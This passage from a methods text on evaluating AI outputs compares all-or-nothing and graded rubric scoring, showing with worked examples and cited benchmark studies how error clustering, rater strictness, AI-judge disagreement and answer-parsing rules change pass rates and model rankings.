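| Pairs | 3.0 | 60% and 35% | 2.6 |
| Groups of five | 1.9 | 81% and 66% | 1.8 |
| All twenty | 1.0 | 95% and 90% | 1.0 |

The average scores are 95% and 90% in every row. As failures cluster, the average loses most of its statistical advantage because the 20 criteria increasingly repeat the same information. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 verdicts as independent would be much too confident. It is safer to treat each artefact's total as one observation and calculate the standard error from the spread of those totals.

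Real criteria overlap. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tested for redundant pairs of criteria, meaning pairs whose verdicts were still related after accounting for the overall quality of the response. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, the share of redundant pairs was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points higher than expected by chance. Among the pairs with the least similar wording, it was within 0.7 points of chance.

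Vietnam's school-leaving exam allows a direct check of the formula. One type of question has four true-or-false statements, and Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models on it in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*. Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% of the statements correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get all four right on $0.926^4 \approx 74\%$ of the questions, but it did so on 81%. Some questions are harder than others, which is enough to make errors cluster.

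The formula is much less accurate for repeated attempts at the same task. In the software benchmark by Vrdoljak and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs. If every run had the same independent chance of full credit, the model would earn it on all five runs for about one task in 750. It did so for 9 tasks out of 100. The average score is therefore a poor basis for calculating a pass rate, and an evaluator who wants one should measure it.

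Repeating the same tasks is also a poor substitute for adding more tasks. When Vrdoljak and colleagues considered only the variation between runs, the uncertainty in the models' scores ranged from ±0.4 to ±1.9 points. When they also allowed for the choice of tasks, it ranged from ±3.3 to ±5.5 points.

### When rankings hold and when they flip

Since $p^n$ rises with $p$, the two rules would always rank models in the same order if every model's errors were spread in the same way. But for a model that meets an average share $m$ of $n$ criteria, the all-met pass rate $P$ can lie anywhere in the range

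$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - n(1-m)\bigr) \le P \le m .$$

The strict pass rate for a given average score is lowest when the failures are spread across as many drafts as possible, and highest when they are concentrated in as few as possible. With 20 criteria and an average of 95%, the pass rate can be anywhere from 0%, if every draft fails one criterion, to 95%, if 5% of the drafts fail all 20 and the rest fail none.

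Suppose a consistent model makes exactly one mistake in each of 50 fault trees, while an erratic model gets 40 trees completely right but fails half the criteria on the other 10. The consistent model has a higher average score (95% versus 90%) but a lower pass rate (0% versus 80%). An analyst who corrects every draft might well prefer the consistent model, especially if it always makes the same mistake. Somebody who needs finished trees would prefer the erratic model, provided they can recognise the 10 bad trees.

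The Vietnamese exam provides a real example. It gives 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1 point for one, two, three or four correct statements in a question, so the last correct statement is worth as much as the first three together. On the four questions of this type in the 2026 biology paper, Qwen3.5-27B judged 11 of the 16 statements correctly. The researchers also submitted the same pattern of answers for every question without looking at it, and this pattern also got 11 right. The model got 3, 2, 3 and 3 statements right and earned 1.75 points, while the fixed pattern got 2, 4, 1 and 4 right and earned 2.35. The stricter marking favored the fixed pattern because its correct answers happened to be concentrated in two questions. Four questions are too few to compare models reliably under this rule.

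Across all the exams, Claude Sonnet 5 judged more statements correctly than Qwen3.5-27B (93.5% against 92.6%) but earned slightly fewer points per question (0.881 against 0.884). The difference in points is too small to matter, but the official rule removed Claude Sonnet 5's lead. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a model as accurate as Claude Sonnet 5 could earn between 0.869 and 0.932 points per question, depending on how its errors cluster.

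Model rankings are more likely to stay the same under strict and graded scoring when the models fail in similar ways. Sharma and colleagues compared two-level and three-level scoring of AI research reports and found the same ranking under both.

| System | With half marks | Without half marks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

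Removing half marks lowers a system's score by half the share of criteria it partly met. Excluding criteria that subtract points, that share was about 12% for Gemini, 13% for OpenAI and 16% for Perplexity. Gemini would have lost its 1.3-point lead over OpenAI only if its share had been at least 2.6 points higher than OpenAI's, but it was slightly lower. An evaluator can make this check before debating whether to allow half marks. The check does not apply to a rule that passes an output only if it meets every criterion, because the strict and graded scores both add up results for individual criteria.

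A graded score can also be a weak guide to which outputs pass a strict check. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) compared rubric scores from four AI judges with strict checks of the final answers and found a correlation of only 0.36. Only 34% of the outputs in the top tenth by rubric score passed. Some models also received higher rubric scores than others even after the analysis controlled for the task and the strict result. Experts would need to examine the work to find out whether the rubric was too generous or the strict check rejected valid alternatives.

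### Both rules on the same software tasks

Vrdoljak and colleagues report graded scores and full-credit rates for seven models, each of which attempted 100 tasks five times.

| Model | Graded score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
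| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

The last four models have graded scores from 32.2% to 40.0%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead. It leads Qwen 3.8 Max by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval: 3.0 to 11.0). The uncertainty ranges of the two individual scores overlap, but the researchers compared the models task by task, which removes much of the noise from differences in task difficulty.

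When only full credit counts, the same four models score between 1.0% and 3.8%. Gemini and DeepSeek each earned full credit at least once on nine tasks, which is little evidence that Gemini is better. DeepSeek also moves ahead of Qwen, with 15 successful runs to 5, but these runs came from so few tasks that the change in order could easily be due to chance. Graded scoring doesn't separate every model either, because the three lowest scores are too close to rank.

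Which of the top two models is better depends on what the user needs. Claude Opus 5.5 has the higher graded score, although its 3.6-point lead could be due to chance. It also produced a perfect solution at least once on more tasks. GPT-6 Astra produced perfect solutions in all five attempts on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. An engineer who can generate several drafts and reliably pick out the good one might choose Claude Opus 5.5, while one who will generate only one draft might prefer GPT-6 Astra for its consistency.

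The graded scores already include the benchmark's caps and gates for serious faults. Vrdoljak and colleagues write that removing them would leave the ranking unchanged, but their own figures suggest that Grok 4.6 would gain 2.9 points and reach 35.1%, passing Qwen at 34.7% and DeepSeek at 33.6%. This change matters little because the three models were nearly tied to begin with.

### Near zero and near full marks

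The four weaker models show a floor effect, which occurs when a test is so hard that almost all scores are close to zero and differences in ability are hidden. The researchers had chosen the tasks because they were hard for leading models, which made this more likely. A ceiling effect is the same problem at the top of the scale.

For 50 artefacts and 20 independent criteria, the loss from using an all-met pass depends heavily on how good the models are.

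| Share of criteria met | Average scores: gap in standard errors | All-met pass rates | All-met pass rates: gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | 4.7 | 0.004% and 0.08% | 0.2 |
| 90% and 95% | 4.3 | 12% and 36% | 2.9 |
| 98% and 99% | 1.8 | 67% and 82% | 1.7 |

With weak models, the average score easily detects a 10-point difference that the pass rate misses, because neither model is likely to produce even one draft that meets every criterion. With very good models, the two measures are almost equally informative, because most failed drafts contain only one mistake and partial credit adds little. A gap between average scores of 98% and 99% becomes a 15-point gap in pass rates, but the difference between the models is about as certain under either measure.

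Strict scoring also misses progress below the pass mark. Qin and colleagues compared AI agents with and without written instructions for the type of task. In 879 matched pairs the agent failed both times, so pass/fail scoring recorded no change. The checklist score rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of those pairs and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. The 0.10 threshold was well above the researchers' estimate of measurement noise, 0.037. But an agent's performance can also vary by luck between attempts, which would produce roughly this balance of gains and losses. Repeated runs are needed to show whether the instructions caused the differences in the graded scores.

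At the other end, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 scored 9.67 and 9.64 out of 10 on the Vietnamese exams, with full marks on 8 of 18. Stricter marking did not help to separate them. On the true-or-false questions, Claude Opus 5 led by 0.6 percentage points when Nguyen and colleagues scored each statement separately, but by only 0.001 points per question under the official rule, because GPT-5.5's errors were concentrated in fewer questions. Harder questions would separate the two models better than a stricter rule.

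Results of 0% and 100% also need a suitable confidence interval. The standard formula takes the observed pass rate $\hat p$ from $N$ drafts and adds and subtracts $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$. If all 50 drafts pass, the result is "100%, plus or minus 0", which is absurd. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, a method for evaluating AI in software engineering, recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail results:

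$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}, \qquad z = 1.96 .$$

For 50 passes out of 50, this gives a range from 92.9% to 100%. So a model that has drawn the logic of 50 fault trees correctly may still get as many as about 1 in 14 wrong. The evaluator would need about 380 trees, all correct, to lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 1%. Readers therefore need to know how many drafts were checked to interpret a zero in a table of critical errors.

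### Different faults behind the same zero

*IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on engineering knowledge, and its results show in detail what strict and graded scores each leave out. The benchmark has 43,282 questions from seven industries, including aerospace, electric power and chemicals, and sorts them into memory, comprehension, reasoning and engineering application. One application question asks how to find the likely source of a pressure drop in a spacecraft's fluid pipes when no sensor detects leaks directly.

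An AI judge, Qwen-Plus, scored the application answers from 1 to 10. For a smaller set of questions, it also applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which an answer had to cover every key point of the reference answer and contradict none of them. Qwen-Plus was also one of the tested models. Of the 195 answers of its own that scored at least 8, 132 (68%) failed the all-or-nothing rule.

The other 63 answers cover 18% of the set's 350 application questions, which is exactly the model's overall pass rate, so it seems that only answers with higher graded scores passed. Even among those answers, the strict rule rejected two thirds.

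The graded rubric allows no more than 5 points for an answer with factual errors, so if the judge followed it, most of the rejected answers were probably incomplete or gave a different explanation from the reference. Leniency may also explain part of the difference, since the judge scored 50 application answers an average of 0.9 points higher than three experts did.

Each reasoning question had four options, at least two of them right, and a model scored only if it chose exactly the right set. Wang and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type. Of the GPT models' wrong answers, 70% included every right option but added wrong ones. Of the DeepSeek models' wrong answers, 51% left out right options but added no wrong ones. The figures below show these errors as shares of all the models' answers.

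| | GPT models | DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 64% | 55% |
| Includes a wrong option | 30% | 22% |
| Leaves out a right option | 11% | 32% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because some answers both included something false and left something out. GPT models were more often exactly right, but DeepSeek models were less likely to include something false. Strict scoring could therefore rank either group first, depending on which errors fail an answer. DeepSeek would lead by 78% to 70% if only false statements did, and GPT would lead by 89% to 68% if only omissions did.

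The choice between them should depend on how the answer will be used. If the question is which component failures disable the pressure vessel's trip, an extra component gives an engineer more to check, but a missing controller may go unnoticed. If the question is which safeguards protect the vessel, inventing a safeguard is worse than omitting a real one, because it makes the vessel look safer than it is.

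A zero can also reflect a poor question. In one question, models had to name the key threats to underground mine safety identified in a particular analysis. Fourteen of the 18 models failed. GPT-5 left out workplace safety management, DeepSeek-V3.1 left out the condition of the mine's six major systems, and Qwen-Plus added employee health. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that general knowledge of mine safety would hardly be enough to find the exact set.

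The 18 models averaged 0.51 on these questions under exact matching and 0.85 under F1, which gives credit for a partial match. But F1 also gives a high score to a model that selects every option. In a sample of 100 of the questions, 45 had two right options, 54 had three and one had four. Choosing all four options every time would give an average F1 of about 0.77 and an exact-match score of 0.01. A graded score of 0.85 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and evaluators should always calculate what a model could score without considering the question.

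Wang and colleagues also tested whether the scoring rule changed their conclusions about which kinds of question are hard. They rewrote the memory, comprehension and reasoning questions as open questions, so that all had the same format, and scored ten models' answers under both rules.

| Rule, with Qwen-Plus as judge | Memory | Comprehension | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
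| All-or-nothing | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Memory questions look harder than comprehension questions under graded scoring but easier under strict scoring. The reversal held for all ten models under strict scoring, and also with GPT-6-sol as the judge. The likely cause is the length of the reference answers. A memory question may need a single fact, while a comprehension question needs several points. The chance of getting every point right falls as the number of points grows, much as $p^n$ does, where $p$ is the chance of getting each point right and $n$ is the number of points. Comparing pass rates for a 5-criterion hazard worksheet and a 40-criterion fault tree raises the same problem.

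Reasoning questions were harder than comprehension questions in 51 of 52 comparisons across models, formats, rules and judges. This finding is therefore much safer to rely on than the relative difficulty of memory and comprehension questions.

### Steady progress that looks sudden

Strict scoring can also distort comparisons between successive versions of a model. Suppose five versions meet an average of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of 20 independent criteria. If an output must meet all 20 to pass, the pass rates are 0.004%, 0.08%, 1%, 12% and 100%. The average rises in equal steps, while the pass rate barely changes across the first three versions and then rises steeply.

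This effect was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities", a term Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022 for abilities that seem absent in smaller language models and appear abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. Progress that looked sudden under all-or-nothing metrics looked smooth and predictable under continuous metrics applied to the same outputs.

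*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the mechanism with a hidden score and a cut-off, much as Cole did for merged grades. When most scores lie just below the cut-off, a small improvement moves many of them above it.

Later work found that this explains only some of the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two large sets of multiple-choice questions to test models at different stages of training. It scored them on ordinary accuracy and on two continuous measures based on the probabilities they gave to the answers. All three scores began to improve only after the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, had fallen below a certain level. A review, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), similarly concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. Another review,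 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports sharp changes in continuous metrics and in models' internal workings during single training runs.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues did not say in 2023 that researchers should stop using strict metrics. The jump in the pass rate from 12% to 100% is real to a user who needs a fault tree with no errors. It would surprise only an evaluator who had been watching the pass rate alone, since the average score had been rising steadily.

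Evaluators can also get early warning without giving partial credit. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that Hu and colleagues published in 2024. It estimates the probability of passing each task precisely enough to detect very small values, and researchers can use results from small models to predict those of larger ones. A model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts and another that solves it once in 50 would both probably score zero on a single attempt, even though the second succeeds 20 times as often. The method requires a very large number of attempts, which is practical if a program checks the fault trees but hardly possible if engineers have to.

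## Comparing scores from different evaluators

The comparisons so far assume that the same raters scored every model. Suppose instead that one supplier reports a 70% pass rate for its AI system's fault trees, and a rival reports 60% from a different evaluator. The first system may be better, or its evaluator may have been more lenient.

### Repeatability, agreement and strictness

A rater is repeatable if they give the same artefact the same score twice. Two raters agree if they give the same artefact the same score. A rater who passes less of the same work overall than another is stricter.

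For example, two engineers each judge whether 300 fault trees justify assuming that failures are independent. Three AI models produced 100 of the trees each. One engineer accepts weaker justifications than the other.

| Model | Passes from the lenient engineer | Passes from the strict engineer |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 60 |
| Y | 80 | 45 |
| Z | 70 | 30 |

Both engineers rank the models in the same order, and each may give perfectly repeatable scores. But if the supplier of Z hires the lenient engineer and the supplier of X hires the strict one, Z gets 70% and X gets 60%, so the worst model looks better than the best.

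If the lenient engineer also passes every tree that the strict one passes, they agree on 65% of the trees, with a kappa of 0.34. Two raters' pass rates cannot differ by more than the share of artefacts on which they disagree, which is 35% here. High agreement therefore limits how much two raters can differ in strictness, while repeatability and similar rankings do not.

### Where yes-or-no criteria give similar results

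*LED-BENCH*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), tests AI models with 377 questions about 107 large engineering drawings (mechanical, architectural and transport). A response scores 1 only if it includes all the required content and contradicts none of it. Different wording and exact unit conversions are acceptable, but a response with a swapped value or the wrong component scores 0.

Three AI judges vote on each response. To check them, a human reviewer scored 90 responses without seeing the votes and agreed with the majority on 86 (95.6%, kappa 0.90). The human and AI pass rates on this sample can therefore differ by at most 4.4 percentage points. The reviewer agreed with 69 of the 71 unanimous votes and with the majority in 17 of the 19 split votes. A split vote is a sensible reason to ask a person, but reviewing only split votes would have missed two of the four disagreements.

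The judges and the reviewer compared responses with a written reference answer and did not look at the drawing. Their agreement shows that they applied the criterion the same way, but if a reference answer were wrong, they would all have made the same mistake. Annotators with engineering backgrounds had checked the reference answers against the drawings.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 284 software engineering tasks, also uses yes-or-no criteria. Three experts reviewed every task, and the researchers dropped any criterion that at least two experts found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. Claude Opus 4.5 then judged 30 answers five times each and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 criteria.

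Different raters agreed less closely than this. Three AI judges from different companies had kappas of 0.74 to 0.84 with one another on 1,306 verdicts, and AI judges had kappas of 0.78 to 0.88 with people on a separate sample of 200. Reporting only the 99.2% would make the scores look more dependable than they are, because a judge can repeat the same mistake five times. Raghavendra and colleagues advise developers to keep the judge's version fixed and to compare models only when the same judge scored them.

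Even rare changes of verdict can matter when an answer must meet every criterion. Four of the 510 criteria (0.8%) did not receive a unanimous verdict. If each belonged to a different answer, they could change the result for 4 of the 30 answers, or 13%.

### Where AI judges and people apply different standards

Evaluators can differ in strictness even when they give simple verdicts. In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used AI judges on legal tasks that people had also scored. The people gave a positive verdict in 47.1% of cases, and the AI judges did so in 55.6% to 62.9%.

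The difference between raters grows when a draft has to meet every criterion. With 20 independent criteria, a rater who passes each one 95% of the time would pass 36% of drafts, and a rater who passes each one 90% of the time would pass 12%. The two models in the earlier example had the same gap, so a reader could not tell from the pass rates alone whether the raters or the models differed.

The researchers tried to improve agreement by removing unreliable criteria. They gave each criterion the score

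$$\frac{1 + \text{number of answers on which all AI judges agreed}}{2 + \text{number of answers judged}}$$

and, in the strictest version, kept only criteria that scored at least 0.80. With ten answers, a criterion on which the judges agreed nine times scores 0.83 and stays. One on which they agreed eight times scores 0.75 and goes.

This raised kappa between the AI judges' majority and the human labels from 0.60 to 0.74 but did not fully remove the difference in strictness. The filter can't detect a criterion on which every AI judge is too lenient, because the judges agree with one another. On the legal tasks, a criterion's score was only weakly related to agreement with people (correlation 0.13). On the financial tasks, where the reference labels came from AI, the correlation was 0.56 to 0.59.

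Filtering also removes a lot of the rubric. On one group of financial tasks, only 286 of 624 criteria remained. In a safety rubric, a criterion that the judges disagree on may be important, such as whether the draft justifies assuming that failures are independent. The evaluator should therefore try to rewrite it before dropping it.

AI judges can also be stricter than people. In *LLM-Based Automated State Machine Generation and Assessment*, Abdelrahman Ibrahim, Miller and colleagues had AI models draw state machines for nine university exercises. A state machine is a diagram of how a system moves between conditions, such as a dishwasher going from washing to drying. The researchers used graded scoring, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each element of the reference solution. Two people scored the diagrams made by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and settled their differences, and three AI judges then scored the same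 diagrams.

When human evaluators gave an element 0.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 0 in 72% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 64% and GPT-5.5 in 44%. The researchers conclude that AI judges withhold credit that people give, but do not give credit where people gave none. GPT-5.5 fits the second part of this conclusion less well. It gave some credit to about a third of the elements that people had scored 0, and in a safety analysis unearned credit is more dangerous than withheld credit.

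Counting 0.5 as a failure would hide much of this disagreement without settling what "partially correct" means. The researchers suspect the judges needed examples of work that deserves half marks.

The judges' order of strictness stayed the same when they scored diagrams drawn by GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still the strictest and GPT-5.5 the most generous, but the gap between their shares of full marks narrowed from 6.6 to 5.0 percentage points. A judge's relative strictness may therefore hold reasonably well for new artefacts of the same type scored under the same rubric.

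It may not hold for a different task. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary AI judges with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The table shows how often people, a decision model called Jev and three language models marked the same yes-or-no criteria as met.

| Rater | Students' chemistry answers | Chatbots' health advice |
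|---|---|---|
| People | 59.5% | 53.7% |
| Jev | 67.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.7% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.6% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.4% | 52.2% |

GPT-5.6 Luna was slightly more lenient than people on chemistry but much stricter on health advice. Gemini was the strictest judge on chemistry but almost matched the human pass rate on health advice. Correcting Gemini's health scores for its strictness on chemistry would have moved its pass rate further from the human one.

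Jev was too lenient on both sets of yes-or-no criteria, but it scored below people on six of seven sets of mostly graded criteria. It scored essays by language learners about one level too low on a five-level scale. The researchers suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, such as how good an essay must be to earn the top level, but did not test this by adding examples.

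A small change to the instructions also made Jev stricter. When the researchers added a fixed text defining "met" and "unmet", Jev's pass rate on the chemistry answers fell from 78.4% to 67.9%, closer to the human rate. The criteria and the students' answers stayed the same.

AI judges can also agree with one another and still be wrong. On all seven graded sets, they agreed more with one another than with people. For each set, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 wrong answers that Jev gave with the most confidence. The language models repeated 96% of these errors, whereas independent mistakes would have matched about 50% of the time. Adding a second AI judge is therefore a poor substitute for having people score a sample.

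### Top marks and partial credit on graded scales

Raters using a graded scale can differ in how freely they give the top mark. In *What Platform Scores Miss*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied eight AI teaching agents that played roles such as a patient or an expert in conversations with medical students. Three AI evaluators scored 167 conversations on eight aspects of teaching, for a total of 100 points, and repeated every score four times.

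| | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek V4 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical variation between repeats, in points | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Share of scores that were the top mark | 17% | 30% | 51% |
| Average score | 82% | 90% | 92% |
| Range of the eight agents' totals | 61 to 92 | 82 to 95 | 75 to 100 |

All three evaluators were highly repeatable. Their rankings were also broadly similar, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.71 between Claude's ranking and the other two. But with a pass mark of 80, DeepSeek would pass all eight agents, while Claude would fail at least one. DeepSeek was the most repeatable evaluator, but its scores differed least between agents.

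DeepSeek and Qwen gave similar average scores, 90% and 92%, but Qwen gave the top mark far more often. When two agents both get the top mark, no statistical correction can show which was better.

Zhang and colleagues chose Claude as their main evaluator because its scores separated the agents most clearly, but clear separation does not make scores accurate. A medical education expert also scored 40 of the conversations, and Claude's total scores had an intraclass correlation of only 0.51 with the expert's. Since one expert took part, it is unclear how closely two experts would have agreed.

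Two raters can also reward different things, so that neither is stricter on every model. In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) gave four AI models 40 invented cases about treating diseased blood vessels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o each rated the answers on six criteria worth 0, 1 or 2 points, so a model could get at most 480 points from each rater.

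| Model that answered | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Score from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 455 | 409 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 441 | 446 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 431 | 273 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 270 | 301 |

The intraclass correlation between the two raters, Claude and GPT-4o, was only 0.15. They disagreed most about Gemini, which scored 90% with Claude and 57% with GPT-4o. The researchers found 15 instances in which Gemini's answer did not fit the case. Claude appears to have given partial credit for good clinical reasoning about the wrong patient, while GPT-4o gave such answers almost nothing. If the 15 errors were in separate answers, those answers were worth up to 180 points, enough to account for the whole 158-point gap between Gemini's two scores.

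The researchers offered that explanation after seeing the scores, and no humans rated the answers, so the study can't show which rater was right. The choice would be easier for a safety analysis. A well-reasoned fault tree for the wrong vessel should get 0 for its logic, because an engineer who used it would be relying on an analysis of the wrong system. The rubric should include this rule instead of leaving each rater to decide.

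Multiplying one rater's scores by a fixed factor would not remove this disagreement. GPT-4o scored Gemini lower than Claude did but scored Llama higher, so Gemini and Llama swapped places in the ranking, as did the top two models. Each rater scored the other's answers above its own, the opposite of the favouritism one might expect.

### Hidden scoring rules

Scores can differ even when evaluators' judgements do not, because they may depend on how a program converts a model's response into a score. *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, by Hasan and Lwowski (2026), examines how eight well-known image question-answering tests handle responses that do not clearly choose an option.

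MMAD is a test made up of questions about defects in industrial products. Given a yes-or-no question about a defective part, one model replied only that the object was a nail. MMAD's scoring program chose "Yes" because its spelling was closer to the reply than that of "No", and marked the answer correct. Other tests score such replies by choosing an option at random, assuming "yes", or marking the reply wrong.

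The researchers applied different rules to identical MMAD responses. Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% under the spelling rule and 44.4% when unclear responses counted as wrong. Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% and 52.2%, a difference of 22 points. The choice of rule made no difference for the three other models, which answered with a clear letter, so a developer who tested only those models would not notice the problem.

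Neither rule accurately measured what the models had said. A person read 110 of the unclear responses without knowing the correct answers and found that the model had chosen an option in only 23% of them, yet the spelling rule marked 72% correct. The rule that counted all of them as wrong also rejected the 17% that gave the right answer in words.

Scores can depend on the scoring program even when the answers are clear. One reasoning model repeated the list of options before giving its answer. It scored 68.9% when the program read the first option letter in the response and 78.4% when the program read the last. MMAD's own scoring programs include both versions. In another test, the program accepted "The answer is X." but not "The answer is (X)." Accepting both forms, and marking the remaining unclear responses wrong, raised Llama's score from 44.8% to 74.3%.

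Changing only the rule for unclear responses did not reliably change the ranking of the models. The main danger is therefore in comparing scores across reports or against a fixed pass mark.

Human labels can have hidden rules too. In the essay scores that Rao and Callison-Burch used, nearly half of the averages of two people's scores fell exactly between two levels. Another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, scored 0.46 levels below the human labels if the researchers rounded these averages up, but almost exactly matched them if they rounded down, so the conclusion that it was too strict depended on the rounding.

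For fault trees, the usual problem would be a file that does not open or an unreadable diagram. If 10 of 50 files are unreadable and 30 of the other 40 trees pass, the pass rate is 75% without the unreadable files and 60% with them counted as failures. The lower figure is the better guide for an engineer who needs a usable tree, but readers should see both.

A rater's verdict may be missing through no fault of the model. Li and colleagues score a missing answer as 0 but exclude a response if too few valid votes remain to determine its score. Evaluators who use such a rule should report how many responses they exclude.

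### What a report should state

Hasan and Lwowski recommend reporting how often responses did not fit the expected format, how the program looked for the answer, and the scores under at least two rules. An evaluator of safety documents also needs to describe the raters and their decisions. The table gives examples for the pressure vessel.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Full text of the rubric and the raters' instructions | The wording of criterion 8 and the AI judge's whole prompt |
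| Treatment of partial answers | An admitted gap scores 0.5 and a false connection scores 0 |
| Treatment of unreadable answers | 3 of 50 files did not open and counted as failures; the pass rate is 60%, or 64% without them |
| Who the raters were | Two fault tree analysts who did not know which model drew the trees, and one AI judge, with its exact version |
| Agreement before discussion | On criterion 8, both analysts failed the same 9 trees, and only one of them failed another 4 |
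| Rule for settling disagreements | A third analyst decides every dispute about the logic |
| Results for each criterion | Every tree's verdict on all ten criteria |
| Results on a shared set | Verdicts on 50 trees that other evaluators also scored |

If every verdict is available, another evaluator can apply different weights or gates to the same judgements. For example, a buyer who needs correct logic can count the trees that meet criteria 7 and 8, even if the original report used a simple sum. Averages for each criterion are not enough, because they do not show which failures occurred in the same tree.

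Scoring the shared set is the most direct way to separate differences between evaluators from differences between models. The set should include plenty of partly correct work, where evaluators are most likely to disagree. For the pressure vessel, it could contain Drafts A and B, the correct tree in both layouts, a good tree for the wrong vessel and a file that does not open. Each evaluator should score the set without seeing the others' verdicts.

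Suppose two evaluators score the same $N$ trees. If $b$ trees pass only with the first evaluator and $c$ pass only with the second, the difference in their pass rates, with an approximate 95% confidence interval, is

$$\frac{b-c}{N} \pm \frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} .$$

If the first evaluator passes 40 of 50 trees and the second passes 30 of those 40 and none of the other 10, then $b = 10$ and $c = 0$. The first is more lenient by 20 percentage points, give or take about 11. That difference is enough to explain the 10-point gap between the 70% and 60% the two suppliers reported.

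The buyer should not just subtract 20 points from the first supplier's result, because the effect of strictness depends on how good the trees are. If most of that supplier's trees are excellent, both evaluators would pass them. It would be safer for each evaluator to score a sample of the other supplier's trees, so that both models are scored by both standards.
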